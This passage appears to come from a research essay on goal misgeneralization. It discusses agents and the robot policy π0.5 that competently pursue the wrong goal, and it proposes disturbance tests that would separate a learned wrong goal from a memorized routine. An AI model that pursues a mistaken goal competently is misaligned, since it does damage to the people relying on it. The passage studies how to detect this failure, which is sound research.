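The reply is that the concept of a misgeneralized goal predicts competent pursuit of the wrong goal, which matters in practice. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres by following an expert. When they paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner and scored far worse than random movement. Similarly, a robot that competently puts the wrong bottle in the bin can do more damage than one that drops everything.

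The concept also affects the choice of remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an improvement that would normally help a policy generalise can make a goal failure worse, because the policy then pursues the wrong goal more competently. For example, better grasping should help a clumsy robot that has understood its instruction, but it would make a robot that reaches for the wrong object complete the wrong task more often.

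Most of this reply also applies to an adjustable routine, though. A policy that skilfully executes the wrong routine is also competent and harmful, and better grasping would probably make the harm worse. A policy with a goal would also be flexible, reaching the same wrong end by routes that no demonstration contains. Since both kinds of policy turn images into actions, they differ in degree.

More varied training data should help whether a policy has learned a wrong goal or a narrow routine, so its success doesn't distinguish between them either. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Equivariant Counterfactual Training lowered the share of familiar behaviour in the 381 robot rollouts from 69% to 47% and raised the share that followed the change from 27% to 48%, although training also updated different parts of the network in the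 two policies.

### Tests that would separate them

The most informative tests would disturb the robot while it is doing the wrong task. Suppose the instruction names the plate, but π0.5 picks up the bowl. An experimenter then knocks the bowl out of the gripper, and it lands somewhere it never was in the demonstrations. If the policy has the goal of getting the bowl onto the cabinet, it should go back for the bowl. If it is replaying a stored movement, it would continue to the cabinet with an empty gripper. If it is following an adjustable routine, it might recover when the new situation resembles the demonstrations, and should do worse the less it resembles them.

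This test needs a control for skill. Suppose π0.5 grasps the bowl in 80% of trials when the bowl starts at the new spot. A recovery rate near 80% after a drop would then be evidence that the policy learned a goal. If the policy could still see the bowl but almost never recovered it, that would be evidence of a memorized routine.

An experimenter could test the same flexibility by blocking the usual route to the cabinet while leaving a longer one open, or by starting the arm from an unfamiliar posture, which corresponds to moving the start in the maze. Both tests should use the source instruction in some trials and a counterfactual one in others. Otherwise, the arm might fail simply because it can't manage the detour or the posture.

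An experimenter could also put the bowl on the cabinet beforehand, so that the usual task is already done, and then ask for the plate. A policy with the goal of getting the bowl onto the cabinet would have no reason to touch it, whereas a memorized routine would send the arm to the bowl's old spot or make it pick the bowl up again. If the arm left the bowl alone far more often than when the bowl stood somewhere else, that would be good evidence of a goal. If the arm made the usual movements anyway, the policy might still have a goal, because demonstrations that always end with a completed task never show a robot what to do after the task is done.
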